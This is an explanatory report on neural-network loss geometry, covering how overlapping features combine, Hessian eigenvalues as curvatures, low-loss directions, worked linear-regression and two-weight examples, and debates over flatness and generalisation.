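# How neural networks combine overlapping features, and which weight changes keep the loss low

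## What a feature, an overlap and a low-loss direction are

A neural network is a function that turns an input (an image, a sentence, a pair of numbers) into an output. Its weights, a long list of adjustable numbers, determine which function it is. Training changes the weights step by step to lower the loss, a single number that measures how far the outputs are from the targets on a set of examples. The output of a trained network usually depends on several properties of the input, which researchers call features. A classifier of handwritten digits might respond to a closed loop, a long vertical stroke and the total amount of ink. These features tend to occur together, so each carries some information about the others, and their values may pass through the same neurons on the way to the output.

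This report covers two questions: how overlapping features combine, including whether the output uses all of them and in what proportions, and which changes to the weights keep the loss low. The second question is easier to understand by picturing a space with one axis per weight. A trained network is one point in that space, usually near the bottom of a valley of the loss. It can move a long way in some directions before the loss rises much, but hardly at all in others. Both questions lead to the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, which a person can work out by hand for a small enough network.

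People study this geometry for different reasons. Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability*, want to reverse-engineer networks, and argue that many weights take no part in the computation and obscure the ones that do. Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, use the geometry to remove memorised text from language models. Older work links wide, flat valleys to generalisation (good performance on examples outside the training set).

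### Features and their overlaps

Researchers don't agree on a definition of "feature". In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage and colleagues (2022) consider three: any function of the input, a concept that humans can understand, and a property for which a large enough network reliably develops a neuron. They are uneasy with the first, and broadest, because it counts "cat plus car" as a feature just as much as "cat" or "car". *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists other uses of the word, including a direction in a layer's activation space and a node in a circuit.

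A feature is a property of the input that the network's output depends on, and its hidden direction is the vector that encodes it. Much of the confusion about features comes from using the same word for both. *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (2026) distinguishes a feature's activation, a number that measures how strongly some pattern is present in the input, from its feature vector, the direction in a layer along which that number is stored.

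Take a layer of two neurons that processes short texts. Let φ₁ be 1 if the text is in French and 0 otherwise, and let φ₂ be 1 if the text mentions a dog. Suppose the layer stores the sum

h = φ₁ u₁ + φ₂ u₂, with u₁ = (1, 0) and u₂ = (0.6, 0.8).

Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) adopt this additive model in their survey, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*. An English text about a dog produces the activations (0.6, 0.8). A readout along u₁ should return 0 because the text is not in French, but it returns 0.6. This error is called interference, and it occurs because the hidden directions u₁ and u₂ overlap, with inner product u₁·u₂ = 0.6.

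Features can also overlap as functions, with no reference to any layer. Take eight texts, four of them in French, and score each property +1 or −1. Suppose an accented letter appears in three of the French texts and in one of the others. The properties "in French" and "has an accented letter" then agree on six texts and disagree on two, so the average of their product is (6 − 2)/8 = ½. Each property averages zero over the eight texts, so this inner product is also their correlation. (With scores of 0 and 1 it would not be: two unrelated properties would still have a positive average product, simply because they sometimes coincide.)

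Neither kind of overlap implies the other. The features "in French" and "about dogs" may be uncorrelated across the texts while their hidden directions interfere. A network could also store "in French" and "has an accented letter" along perpendicular directions, even though those features are correlated.

Two hidden directions with a non-zero inner product must share at least one neuron. Perpendicular directions can share neurons too, as Shi and colleagues show by rotating a pair of them. With u₁ = (0.8, 0.6) and u₂ = (−0.6, 0.8), both neurons respond to both features, yet a readout along u₁ still returns φ₁ exactly. A neuron that responds to several features therefore doesn't prove that those features overlap. Overlap is unavoidable when a layer represents more features than it has neurons, which is called superposition. For example, three features in a layer of two neurons can't all have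 perpendicular directions.

### Two things called quadratic loss

"Quadratic loss" sometimes means squared-error loss, which is half the mean squared difference between output and target, and sometimes the quadratic approximation, which is the second-order Taylor expansion of any smooth loss around a minimum. Vaintrob and Panickssery (2023) use it for the approximation in *The Low-Hanging Fruit Prior and sloped valleys in the loss landscape*. Their accompanying toy calculation uses cross-entropy rather than squared error. Cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct class.

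Squared-error loss, in turn, need not be quadratic in the weights. Consider a network with two weights in a row, so that the output is pqx, and let the target be x, with inputs whose mean square is 1. The squared-error loss is

L = ½ (pq − 1)²,

a polynomial of degree four in p and q. The two meanings coincide if the output is linear in the weights, as in linear regression. Everywhere else the quadratic approximation holds only for small steps, and how small depends on the network.

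### The Hessian of squared-error loss

Write w for the weights, f for the output on one example and y for its target. Let g be the gradient of the output with respect to the weights, the list of rates at which f changes as each weight changes. With E[·] for the average over training examples, the loss is

L(w) = ½ E[(f − y)²].

Differentiating once brings down the residual f − y and, by the chain rule, a factor of g:

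∇L = E[(f − y) g].

The residual and g both depend on the weights, so the second derivative has two terms by the product rule:

H = E[g gᵀ] + E[(f − y) ∇²f].

This matrix H is the Hessian. The entry of g gᵀ in row i and column j is gᵢgⱼ, and ∇²f holds the second derivatives of the output. *Finite-step statistical mechanics of scale-invariant learning* (2026) gives the same formula but averages over the whole population of inputs. For a network with several outputs, H sums the terms from each output. *Empirical Analysis of the Hessian of Over-Parametrized Neural Networks* (Sagun, Evci and colleagues, 2017) gives the general version for other losses, in which the loss's second derivative with respect to the output multiplies g gᵀ and its first derivative replaces the residual.

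The term with ∇²f vanishes if the network fits every training example exactly, because all residuals are then zero. It also vanishes if the output is linear in the weights, because ∇²f is then zero. Fort and Ganguli (2019), in *Emergent properties of the local geometry of neural loss landscapes*, point out that theories which treat very wide networks as linear in their weights drop the term for this reason. The term need not vanish at a minimum, where the average of (f − y)g is zero but individual residuals can still be large because their contributions to the average cancel. Sagun and colleagues argue that one can still ignore the term if the residuals and the second derivatives are uncorrelated, but this assumption has to be checked for each network.

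Bushnaq and colleagues avoid this problem by replacing the targets with the network's own outputs at its current weights, then measuring how far a change in the weights moves the outputs. Every residual is zero before the weights change, so the full Hessian is the average of g gᵀ, up to a constant factor, even if the network has not finished training.

At a minimum the gradient of the loss is zero, and a small step d in weight space raises the loss by

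L(w + d) − L(w) ≈ ½ dᵀH d.

If only the g gᵀ term remains, the right-hand side equals ½ E[(g·d)²]. Since g·d is the first-order change in one example's output, the loss rises by half the mean squared change in the outputs. At this order, a step leaves the loss unchanged exactly when it leaves the output on every training example unchanged. Sagun and colleagues print the expansion without the ½, so comparing curvatures between papers requires checking the factors of two.

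### Eigenvalues as curvatures

A symmetric matrix such as H has a full set of perpendicular eigenvectors, directions v for which Hv = λv. A step of length s along such a direction raises the loss by ½λs², so the eigenvalue λ is the curvature of the loss in that direction. The curvature in any other direction is an average of the eigenvalues, weighted by the direction's squared components along the eigenvectors. So if 1% of a direction's squared length lies along an eigenvector with eigenvalue 800, and no eigenvalue is negative, the curvature in that direction is at least 8.

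At p = q = 1, the two-weight network fits exactly, the gradient of its output is (x, x), and the Hessian is a 2-by-2 matrix of ones. The Hessian has eigenvalue 2 in the direction that raises both weights equally, and eigenvalue 0 in the direction that raises one and lowers the other by the same amount. A step of length 0.1 in the first direction raises the loss by about 0.01. In the second direction, the exact loss after a step of length s is s⁴/8, which is 0.0000125 for s = 0.1.

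So a zero eigenvalue does not guarantee a flat direction. Here the loss is zero along the curve pq = 1, but a straight line in the zero-eigenvalue direction leaves that curve, and a step of length 1 along the line raises the loss to 0.125. Bushnaq and colleagues warn about this kind of quartic growth, so they prefer to measure the volume of weight space where the loss is below a threshold rather than count zero eigenvalues.

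In the same network, the gradient of the output is zero at p = q = 0, so g gᵀ contributes nothing. The residual term alone produces eigenvalues of 1 and −1, which makes the point a saddle. Negative curvature under squared-error loss always comes from the residual term, because an average of g gᵀ cannot have a negative eigenvalue.

Researchers have repeatedly found that the eigenvalues in trained networks form a large bulk near zero, with a few outliers far above it. Sagun and colleagues trained small classifiers on 2, 5, 10, 20 and 50 clusters of points. Using ReLU neurons (which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive ones unchanged), full-batch gradient descent and a cutoff chosen by eye, they counted 2, 5, 10, 21 and 49 outliers, or about one per class. With tanh neurons, the count matched the number of classes much less closely. When they widened the hidden layers of a digit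 classifier from 10 neurons to 70, the upper end of the spectrum kept its shape. Some small negative eigenvalues remained after long training, so these networks had not strictly reached a minimum. In *The Full Spectrum of Deepnet Hessians at Scale*, Papyan (2018) found the same bulk and outliers in an image network with 28 million weights, and traced the outliers to the gradient outer products and most of the bulk to the residual term.

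Vigna and Bontemps (2026), in *Hessian Surgery*, measured the gap between outliers and bulk in a ResNet-50 image classifier fine-tuned on the ten classes of the CIFAR-10 image set, using cross-entropy loss. Among roughly 23.6 million eigenvalues, they found eight clear outliers, ranging from 829 down to 20, while the median in the bulk was 0.013. In the quadratic approximation, a step of length 0.1 raises the loss by about 4 along the top eigenvector and by less than 0.0001 along a median direction. They also took twenty steps of that length through the bulk, and the loss changed by less than 0.001. Because the eigenvalues were estimated from 128 images at a time, the largest varies by a factor of about 1.5 between runs, but it is still more than four orders of magnitude above the bulk median.

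The cause of this pattern is less settled. Sagun and colleagues argue by counting. Each example contributes one g gᵀ, a matrix with a single non-zero eigenvalue, so with M weights and N examples at least M − N eigenvalues of the average are zero. Arjevani (2026), in *Eigenvalues of the Hessian in Deep Learning*, objects that the bulk persists even when examples far outnumber weights, where this argument doesn't guarantee any zero eigenvalues. He attributes the clusters of eigenvalues to a nearby, highly symmetric configuration of the network, whose repeated eigenvalues split apart when something breaks the symmetry. He also reports the pattern under squared-error loss and in regression, so it isn't specific to cross-entropy or classifiers. In regression, which has no classes to count, the number of outliers grows with the number of inputs.

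### What "a direction that generalises" can mean

The phrase has at least three meanings in this literature, and they disagree about whether to look for low curvature or high.

Vaintrob and Panickssery introduce the term "generalisation direction" for a direction in weight space along which the loss increases very little or not at all, so the network can move along it and still do the whole task. The idea is that a simple solution pins down few weights and leaves the rest free, so it sits in a broad valley. McDougall, Avery and Bushnaq (2022), in *Basin broadness depends on the size and number of orthogonal features*, argue that the valley's breadth depends on how many independent features the network has and how large they are. To find generalisation directions in this sense, one looks for eigenvalues near zero. "Low-loss direction" is a plainer name for them.

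Two things weaken the link between low curvature and generalisation. First, moving along a flat direction of the training loss preserves the outputs on the training examples, but can change them on other inputs. If w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ is fitted to the single example (1, 1), raising w₁ and lowering w₂ by the same amount leaves the loss unchanged but changes the prediction for the input (1, 0). Second, the curvature can differ between weights that compute the same function. In the two-weight network, p = 10 and q = 0.1 give the same output as p = q = 1, but the largest eigenvalue is about 100 instead of 2. Sagun and colleagues mention an objection of this kind to measures of sharpness and compare only relative values.

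A second meaning concerns networks that can solve a task in two ways. A direction "generalises" one solution if a step along it preserves that solution and breaks the other, leaving a network that relies on one feature. This report calls it a single-feature direction. In an image classifier that could use either of two features, Vaintrob and Panickssery found that such directions had curvatures within the range of the ten or so largest eigenvalues. They had expected these directions to be flat too, because losing one of two redundant features should not raise the loss, but the features were not fully redundant, since each could settle cases that the other left open. By their own definition, then, a single-feature direction was not a generalisation direction. It was not an eigenvector either, and looked more like a random vector with unusually high curvature.

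In the remaining meaning, which concerns what the weights already contain, a direction "generalises" if the weight vector's component along it carries what works on new examples. This can be tested by splitting the weight vector into its components along the eigenvectors, deleting some of them, and seeing which abilities survive. The evidence suggests that the high-curvature directions are the ones that generalise in this sense. Bernstein, Goddard and colleagues (2026), in *Fisher information and the geometry of memorization in neural networks*, explain this by the fact that curvature averages the squared rate of change in the output over all examples. (The Fisher information is the analogue of E[g gᵀ] for a network that outputs probabilities.) If a direction shifts the output on all of 50,000 examples at rate 1, its curvature is 1. If it shifts the output on one memorised example at rate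 10, and on no other, its curvature is 100/50,000, or 0.002. The memorised example's own loss is very sharp along that direction, but it adds little to the average. Merullo and colleagues describe this as reversing the earlier picture, in which sharpness indicated memorisation.

This is consistent with the search for flat directions. Deleting the component c of the weights along an eigenvector is a step of length |c|, which raises the loss by ½λc² in the quadratic approximation, where λ is the curvature along that eigenvector. When the curvature is low, moving the weights along the direction raises the loss only slightly, and so does deleting what the network stores there, including memorised examples. When the curvature is high, either change raises the loss much more. The formula assumes that the approximation still holds for a step as long as the deleted component, which may not be true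 in a large network.

Another reason for caution about the measurements is that Merullo and colleagues and Bernstein and colleagues compute curvature one layer or weight matrix at a time, because the full Hessian is too big. In *Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale*, Granziol and Juarev (2026) probed the full Hessian of language models with up to 100 billion weights. They report that approximations which ignore the interactions between blocks of weights can have errors as large as the quantity they approximate. The results of the deletion experiments don't depend on these approximations being accurate, since they come from testing the edited network directly, but the eigenvalues reported with them may differ from those of the full Hessian.

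A direction can also have high curvature but contribute little to learning. *BSFA* (2025) splits each training update into a part along the top eigenvectors and a part in the bulk. Rescaling the top part barely changed how fast training converged, while rescaling the bulk part changed it markedly. In *Worker Disagreement Reveals Sharp Directions in Local SGD* (2026), training stalled when the updates kept only their component along the sharp directions. These results concern individual updates, though, whereas the deletion experiments concern what has already accumulated in the weights. The weights may well settle along the sharpest directions early, with most of the later change happening in the bulk.

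## Linear regression on two overlapping features

Linear regression is the simplest model in which two features can overlap, and it can be solved exactly. The model multiplies each feature by a weight and adds the results,

f(x) = w₁φ₁(x) + w₂φ₂(x) + …,

and training adjusts the weights to minimise the squared-error loss. Raising w₁ changes the output at the rate φ₁(x), so the gradient of the output is just the list of feature values. Because the output is linear in the weights, the residual term in the Hessian is zero however badly the model fits. What remains is

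Hᵢⱼ = E[φᵢφⱼ].

The Hessian is a matrix of inner products between features. Its diagonal entries are the features' mean squares, which measure their size, and its other entries are the overlaps. These are overlaps between functions, averaged over the data, rather than between directions in a hidden layer, which a linear model doesn't have. The quadratic approximation of the loss is exact here, even for large weight changes.

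For two features with mean 0, mean square 1 and correlation ρ, the Hessian has 1 on the diagonal and ρ elsewhere. Its eigenvalues are 1 + ρ along the sum direction, which raises both weights equally, and 1 − ρ along the difference direction, which raises one weight and lowers the other by the same amount. The features "in French" and "has an accented letter" have correlation ½, so the curvatures are 1.5 and 0.5. The curvature is lower in the difference direction because a step that way changes the output only on the two texts out of eight where the features disagree, while a step in the sum direction changes it on the other six.

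### Orthogonal features and the breadth of a minimum

McDougall and colleagues built their 2022 argument on this table. They illustrate it with a model that has one input x and three features, namely a constant, x itself and cos x:

f(x) = θ₀ + θ₁x + θ₂ cos x.

The gradient is (1, x, cos x), so the Hessian holds the averages of 1, x², cos²x and the three cross products over the data. If x is spread evenly between −π and π, the cross products all average to zero, and the curvatures are 1 for the constant, 3.29 for x and 0.5 for cos x. If x is spread evenly between −1 and 1 instead, cos x stays between 0.54 and 1, so it is much like the constant feature. The inner product between those two features is then 0.84, and the lowest curvature drops to 0.011, in a direction that raises θ₂ and lowers θ₀ by a little less. The formula for f is the same, but over the narrower range these two weight changes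 nearly cancel, so they barely raise the loss.

The curvatures determine how broad the minimum is. The weights whose loss is within ε of the minimum fill an ellipsoid that extends √(2ε/λ) from its centre along an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ, so its volume is proportional to 1/√(λ₁λ₂…). For two features with mean square 1 and correlation ρ, the area is proportional to 1/√(1 − ρ²). Compared with uncorrelated features, the area is 15% larger at a correlation of 0.5, 2.3 times as large at 0.9, and infinite at 1.

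Each eigenvector also defines a combination of features, with the eigenvector's entries as coefficients. These combinations are orthogonal to each other, and the mean square of each one equals the corresponding eigenvalue. The minimum is therefore broader when the model has fewer or smaller orthogonal features. If two features are identical, the model has fewer orthogonal features than weights, and the minimum is flat in at least one direction.

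Examples can coincide, just as features can. A few months earlier, Hebbar (2022) had made a related argument in *Information Loss --> Basin flatness*. Hebbar argued that a network that discards information about its inputs gives its later layers similar inputs for different examples, and so ends up in a flatter basin. Rohin Shah restated the argument in the comments for a linear model, where each example that the model fits exactly fixes one weighted sum of the weights. If some examples impose the same constraint as others, more directions stay free than the minimum that Sagun and colleagues found by counting weights and examples.

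Bushnaq and colleagues later extended the argument to hidden layers, where the activations are the features for the next matrix of weights. Whenever some weighted sum of a layer's activations is zero on every training example, there is one flat direction for each neuron in the next layer. For example, if two neurons always have equal activations and feed a layer of 50 neurons, there are 50 flat directions, because each of the 50 can increase its weight on one neuron and decrease its weight on the other by the same amount. These directions are flat for steps of any length, since the inputs to the next layer's neurons don't change.

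A practical aim of the 2022 post was to rewrite each layer in terms of orthogonal features, so that no two would be redundant or cancel out. *The Local Interaction Basis* (Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues, 2024) tested a method descended from this idea. The method discards directions that vary little or have no effect on the next layer, and aligns the rest with the directions that affect the next layer most. In a small modular-addition network and a CIFAR-10 classifier, it isolated more of the features that mattered to the computation than principal components did, and those features interacted more sparsely. It did not substantially improve on principal components in two small language models, including GPT-2 small. The method assumes that a layer has no more features than dimensions, which may not be true of language models, but the experiment doesn't establish that this was the cause.

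### What readers objected to

One objection concerned the loss function. A commenter under the post by McDougall and colleagues, writing as carboniferous_umbraculum, pointed out that the derivation treats the network's output as a single number. With several outputs the formula becomes

H = E[JᵀAJ],

where J has one row of weight gradients per output and A holds the second derivatives of the loss with respect to the outputs. Under squared error A is the identity matrix and the table of inner products survives. Bushnaq replied that for the usual losses A should at least be diagonal, in which case it merely gives some outputs more weight than others, and the commenter agreed that the point mattered less than it had seemed.

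That concession was probably too generous. A classifier usually produces raw scores, which a function called softmax converts into probabilities, and cross-entropy then couples the scores. With two classes at probability ½ each, the diagonal entries of A are ¼ and the others are −¼, so raising both scores by the same amount doesn't change the loss. Hebbar had already noted this problem and that it can be fixed by treating the probabilities, rather than the scores, as the outputs. Another problem arises when a classifier fits its labels perfectly. If the scores are the outputs, the entries of A shrink towards zero as the probability of the correct class approaches 1, and every curvature shrinks with them, whatever the features are. In practice the scores keep growing and the loss never reaches a minimum, so Hebbar set classification aside.

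The derivation also assumes a perfect fit to drop the residual term. This assumption matters for networks in general, but not for a linear model, which has no such term.

The commenter objected mainly to the word "feature". In the derivation, a feature is an entry of the gradient. In the example with cos x, these entries are recognisable functions of the input, but only because the model is linear in its weights. Bushnaq answered that he meant what interpretability researchers usually mean by the word, a function from the input to the activation of some neurons. He added that, for very small weight changes, the gradient shows what the network would look like if it were replaced by a single linear layer. He called the result a hint rather than a proof that these inner products are the right tool.

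The two-weight network pqx shows how much the meanings can differ. It depends on one property of the input, x, but its gradient has two entries, qx and px. These two "features" are identical at p = q = 1, but at p = 10 and q = 0.1, where the output is the same, px is a hundred times larger than qx. Counting independent features gives the right answer, one, at both points, but measuring their size does not. Linear regression has a milder version of the problem. Recording a length in metres instead of feet divides the feature's values by 3.28 and its curvature by 10.8, but leaves the best predictions unchanged.

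Even if the formula is correct, breadth cannot distinguish weights that generalise from weights that don't within one linear model. The curvatures depend only on E[φᵢφⱼ], which contains neither the weights nor the targets. Shuffling the targets at random leaves the curvatures unchanged, even though the fitted weights are now useless on new data. *Why I stopped being into basin broadness* makes the underlying observation that a linear network's matrix of gradients is just its inputs. Curvature can therefore only compare models with different features.

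A reply to that post defended the broad-basin idea with singular learning theory, a Bayesian theory of models in which many weight settings compute the same function. Second derivatives can't distinguish the losses w⁴ and w⁶ at w = 0, although w⁶ has the broader basin, so the theory uses a different measure, the learning coefficient, which can distinguish them. This correction is unnecessary for linear regression, where the learning coefficient is half the number of non-zero curvatures, whatever their size. A direction with curvature 0.011 therefore adds as much to the coefficient as one with curvature 3.29.

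### Two noisy copies of the target

Grosse, in *A Toy Model*, a set of lecture notes, describes a regression problem in which every input is the target plus independent noise. With two inputs it is small enough to solve by hand. Let the target t have mean 0 and variance 1, and let

x₁ = t + n₁ and x₂ = t + n₂,

where the noise terms n₁ and n₂ have mean 0 and variance 0.1 and are independent of t and of each other. The inputs are the features. Each has mean square 1.1, and their inner product is 1, because t is all they have in common. The Hessian therefore has 1.1 on the diagonal and 1 elsewhere, with eigenvalue 2.1 in the sum direction and 0.1 in the difference direction.

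The loss is lowest where its gradient is zero. Since each input has inner product 1 with the target, this requires

1.1w₁ + w₂ = 1 and w₁ + 1.1w₂ = 1,

so both weights are 1/2.1, or 0.476. The model uses both features equally, and it gains by doing so because their noise partly averages out. The mean squared error is 0.1/2.1 = 0.048. (The squared-error loss is half of that. The figures below are mean squared errors, which rise by λs² for a step of length s along an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ.)

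A model that uses only x₁ has a best weight of 1/1.1 = 0.909 and a mean squared error of 0.091. Moving to it from the joint solution raises w₁ by 0.433 and lowers w₂ by 0.476. This step is the single-feature direction. Its squared length is 0.414 and it raises the error by 0.0433, so its curvature is 0.0433/0.414 = 0.105. This is slightly above the difference direction's curvature of 0.1 because 0.2% of the step's squared length is in the steep sum direction.

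Setting w₂ to zero and leaving w₁ at 0.476 adds 0.249 to the error, nearly six times as much as the step that readjusts w₁. This step runs along one coordinate axis, where the curvature is 1.1. Most of the added error comes from the output being about half the size it should be, not from lost information. An experimenter who deletes a feature from a network and measures the error can therefore badly overestimate how much the network needed that feature.

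For any noise variance v, the two curvatures are 2 + v and v, the best joint weights are both 1/(2 + v), and the best single weight is 1/(1 + v). The curvature along the single-feature direction is v(1 + v)(2 + v)/(1 + (1 + v)²), which approaches v as the noise shrinks.

| Noise variance | Error using both inputs | Error using one input | Curvature in the difference direction | Curvature in the single-feature direction | Error added by deleting one input |
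|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.333 | 0.500 | 1 | 1.2 | 0.222 |
| 0.1 | 0.048 | 0.091 | 0.1 | 0.105 | 0.249 |
| 0.01 | 0.005 | 0.010 | 0.01 | 0.010 | 0.250 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.250 |

With noise of variance 0.1, the single-feature direction is low-loss, with twenty times less curvature than the sum direction, but it becomes flat only as the noise vanishes and the inputs become identical. With noise of variance 1, each input carries much information that the other lacks, and the direction is not especially low-loss. Deleting an input without readjustment raises the loss by about 0.25 in every row, even the last, where the second input adds no information.

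When the noise is unequal, the less noisy input gets more weight. If the second input's noise has variance 0.4 instead of 0.1, the best weights are 0.741 and 0.185. Their ratio is four to one, the inverse of the ratio of the noise variances. Adding the noisier input still lowers the error from 0.091 to 0.074.

With no noise, any weights that add up to 1 fit the data perfectly, so the training procedure determines how the features combine. Grosse shows that gradient descent never moves the weights along a flat direction, so if they start at zero, they end at the solution with the smallest sum of squared weights, which here is ½ and ½. A small penalty on the squared weights has the same effect. Without the penalty, weights that start unequal keep their difference, and the model may end up relying mostly on one input.

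Curvature also determines how fast the weights learn. Each step of gradient descent with learning rate α multiplies the distance to the minimum along an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ by 1 − αλ. With α = 0.4 and noise of variance 0.1, that factor is 0.16 in the sum direction and 0.96 in the difference direction. Weights that start at zero cover 97% of the distance to the joint solution in two steps. Weights that start at the single-feature solution need about 17 steps to halve their distance to the joint solution, because they have to move along the difference direction, where the loss hardly changes.

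Slow learning in the difference direction is sometimes an advantage. When a model trains on a limited sample with noisy targets, it fits the noise in the low-curvature directions, and Grosse points out that gradient descent learns the common signal quickly and overfits only later. Whitening, which rescales the inputs so that every curvature is equal, speeds up training on the sample, but mainly by making the model overfit sooner. The curvatures become more unequal as more inputs copy the target. Ten copies with noise of variance 0.1 give one direction of curvature 10.1, which carries the signal, and nine of curvature 0.1.

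Two solutions with similar training losses can behave very differently if the inputs change after training. The joint solution has a mean squared error of 0.048, and the solution that uses only x₁ has an error of 0.091. If x₂ fails and reads zero, the joint solution's error rises to 0.297, while the x₁-only solution's error stays the same. If x₁ fails instead, the joint solution's error is again 0.297, but the x₁-only solution outputs zero for every input and its error rises to 1.

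### Why a linear model might predict what networks do

Grosse advises students to check whether any puzzling behaviour in neural networks also occurs in linear regression. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) give solvable models a similar role, and compare kernel regression (linear regression on a fixed set of features, often a very large one) to the harmonic oscillator in physics. They also ask theorists to state where their theories break down, and expect a theory suited to realistic networks to fail in many small, handcrafted cases. Most networks with exact solutions are small and handcrafted, so results from them may also fail to apply to realistic networks.

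Double descent is the best-known case where linear regression has been a good guide to neural networks. As the model or the training set grows, the test error falls, rises to a peak and falls again. Grosse reproduces this with 50 inputs and between 1 and 200 examples. The test error peaks at 50 examples, where the model can only just fit them all. Near that point, chance overlaps between the inputs give the training loss a few directions of very low curvature. Moving the weights along these directions barely changes the training loss, so noise in the targets shifts the fitted weights a long way. The test loss has ordinary curvature in the same directions, so this shift raises the test error.

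*Random Matrix Theory for Deep Learning* (2025) derives a closed-form expression for this peak and a simple scaling law. With p weights, n examples (more than p) and target noise of variance σ², the error on the training inputs, measured against the noiseless targets, is σ²p/n, so doubling the number of examples halves the error.

It is debatable how much this record proves about large networks. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) reports that double descent generally doesn't appear in scaling studies of language models, and suggests that early stopping and similar regularisation may explain its absence. Linear regression predicts this too, since a modest penalty on the squared weights nearly removes the peak in Grosse's experiment. But if double descent seldom occurs in large models, explaining it is weak evidence that the linear model describes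 them.

Vaintrob, in *On the surprising effectiveness of linear regression*, a short post offered as a "hot take", tries to say why the picture should work at all. The argument rests on four assumptions about trained networks, which Vaintrob believes much more firmly than the conclusion:

- A network's internal state splits, at least locally, into many low-level features, each in its own low-dimensional subspace, and the network processes them separately or in small groups.
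- Within such a subspace the data are roughly smooth, so a small patch of them looks like a piece of a flat space.
- The function the network has to learn is roughly linear on a small patch.
- Many weight updates are local, meaning that they noticeably change the output on only a few similar examples.

Locality is easiest to see in a function built as the maximum of several linear functions, which is a rough model of how ReLU networks learn. For example, the absolute value of x is the larger of x and −x. Changing the first of these to 1.1x changes the result only for positive inputs. Vaintrob's example from language models is the circuit that completes "Barack" with "Obama", which can improve without affecting much else. If the assumptions hold, an update of this kind is linear regression, because it fits a nearly linear function to a small patch of nearly flat data.

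This argument works only if the subspaces are low-dimensional. Random points in a high-dimensional space are all far apart, so a small patch contains only one of them. Among a thousand points drawn from a standard Gaussian in 1,000 dimensions, a typical point has its nearest neighbour at a distance of about 42 and its farthest at about 47. Vaintrob says the subspaces needn't be linear, as long as the data cluster in a few dimensions at some layer.

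The argument also doesn't cover learning that isn't local, such as "understanding logic", which Vaintrob says a network might learn in a more diffuse way. A reply to the post objected that this kind of model can't capture hierarchical structure. Linear regression corresponds to data with a single Gaussian distribution, and even a mixture of two Gaussians falls outside the family of distributions that generalises it. The successes Vaintrob cites come mostly from fairly shallow networks trained on handwritten digits or modular addition, so they provide little evidence about deep networks.

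If the argument is right, a network should resemble a collection of regressions at different levels of detail rather than a single regression, with some mixture of linear and nonlinear learning at every level. Almost any observation would fit this loose prediction. Vaintrob proposes a sharper test based on work by Ari Brill, who models data as a random fractal and derives how the error should scale with the fractal's properties. Finding the same scaling within parts of a real learning problem would support the argument.

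Even a successful test would not account for how changes in a network's features affect curvature. In linear regression, the features and their inner products are fixed before training starts. The weights in a network's early layers determine the features that its later layers receive, so changing those weights can also change the inner products.

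## Two-layer networks with linear or squared neurons

The network with output abx is the smallest in which one weight determines the feature that another weight uses. The first weight, a, turns the input x into the feature ax, and the second weight, b, multiplies that feature. This is the earlier network pqx with its weights renamed. With target x and the same inputs as before, the squared-error loss is ½(ab − 1)², and every point with ab = 1 is a minimum.

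At such a point the Hessian's eigenvalues are a² + b² and 0. The largest eigenvalue, called the sharpness, is 2 at (1, 1) and 4.25 at (2, 0.5), although the network computes the same function at both points.

The zero eigenvalue is there whatever the data, because multiplying a by any non-zero number α and dividing b by α leaves the output unchanged on every input. In linear regression, by contrast, a curvature is zero only if some combination of the features is zero on every training example, so one new example can make that curvature positive. The same rescaling works for each hidden neuron in a ReLU network if α is positive, since ReLU(αz) = α ReLU(z).

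### Rescaling and the case against flatness

*Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues, 2017) uses this freedom to argue against the idea that flat minima generalise better. Multiplying the first-layer weights of a one-hidden-layer ReLU network by a positive number α, and dividing the second-layer weights by α, leaves every prediction unchanged. But it shrinks the second derivatives among first-layer weights by a factor of α² and grows those among second-layer weights by the same factor. Unless the Hessian is zero, some choice of α therefore makes the minimum as sharp as one likes, so a flat minimum that generalises well has sharp counterparts that generalise equally well.

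Measuring all the eigenvalues instead of only the largest doesn't help much. In a deeper network, Dinh and colleagues can raise nearly all the non-zero eigenvalues at once, and the number of exceptions is at most the number of entries in the smallest weight matrix. Measuring the volume of the low-loss region doesn't help much either. In the two-weight network, the loss is below ε wherever ab is within √(2ε) of 1. This region is a strip around the curve ab = 1 that narrows as a grows, but its total area is infinite. Dinh and colleagues prove that the volume is also infinite for ReLU networks with one hidden layer, so all minima are equally flat by this measure. They could not find a similar problem with sharpness measured in a random subspace of the weights.

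Bushnaq and colleagues avoid the volume problem by defining the learning coefficient using only the volume near a given minimum. In the two-weight network, the coefficient is ½ at every minimum, because the loss is curved in one direction and flat in the other. But this approach avoids the problem because the coefficient does not depend on how large the curvatures are, which is also true in linear regression.

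Several recent papers redefine flatness so that rescaling can't affect it. *Symmetry-quotient Flatness and Generalization* (2026) treats all rescaled and reordered copies of a network as a single point, measures flatness in the resulting space, and proves links between that flatness and generalisation. *Fisher-Geometric Sharpness and the Implicit Bias of SGD toward Flat Minima* (2026) uses the Fisher information to measure distance in weight space and claims that the resulting sharpness is the same for any two sets of weights that compute the same function.

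Measuring curvature relative to the Fisher information can remove the difference between solutions that generalise and solutions that don't. Under squared-error loss, the analogue of the Fisher information is E[g gᵀ], which equals the Hessian when the fit is perfect. This relative curvature is therefore 1 in every curved direction of every interpolating solution, whether or not the solution generalises. *Rényi Sharpness* (2025) treats invariance as necessary but not sufficient, because invariant measures can differ a lot in how well they track generalisation. *How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?* (2026) does not require invariance, arguing that rescaling is only one of many ways to change the weights without changing the function.

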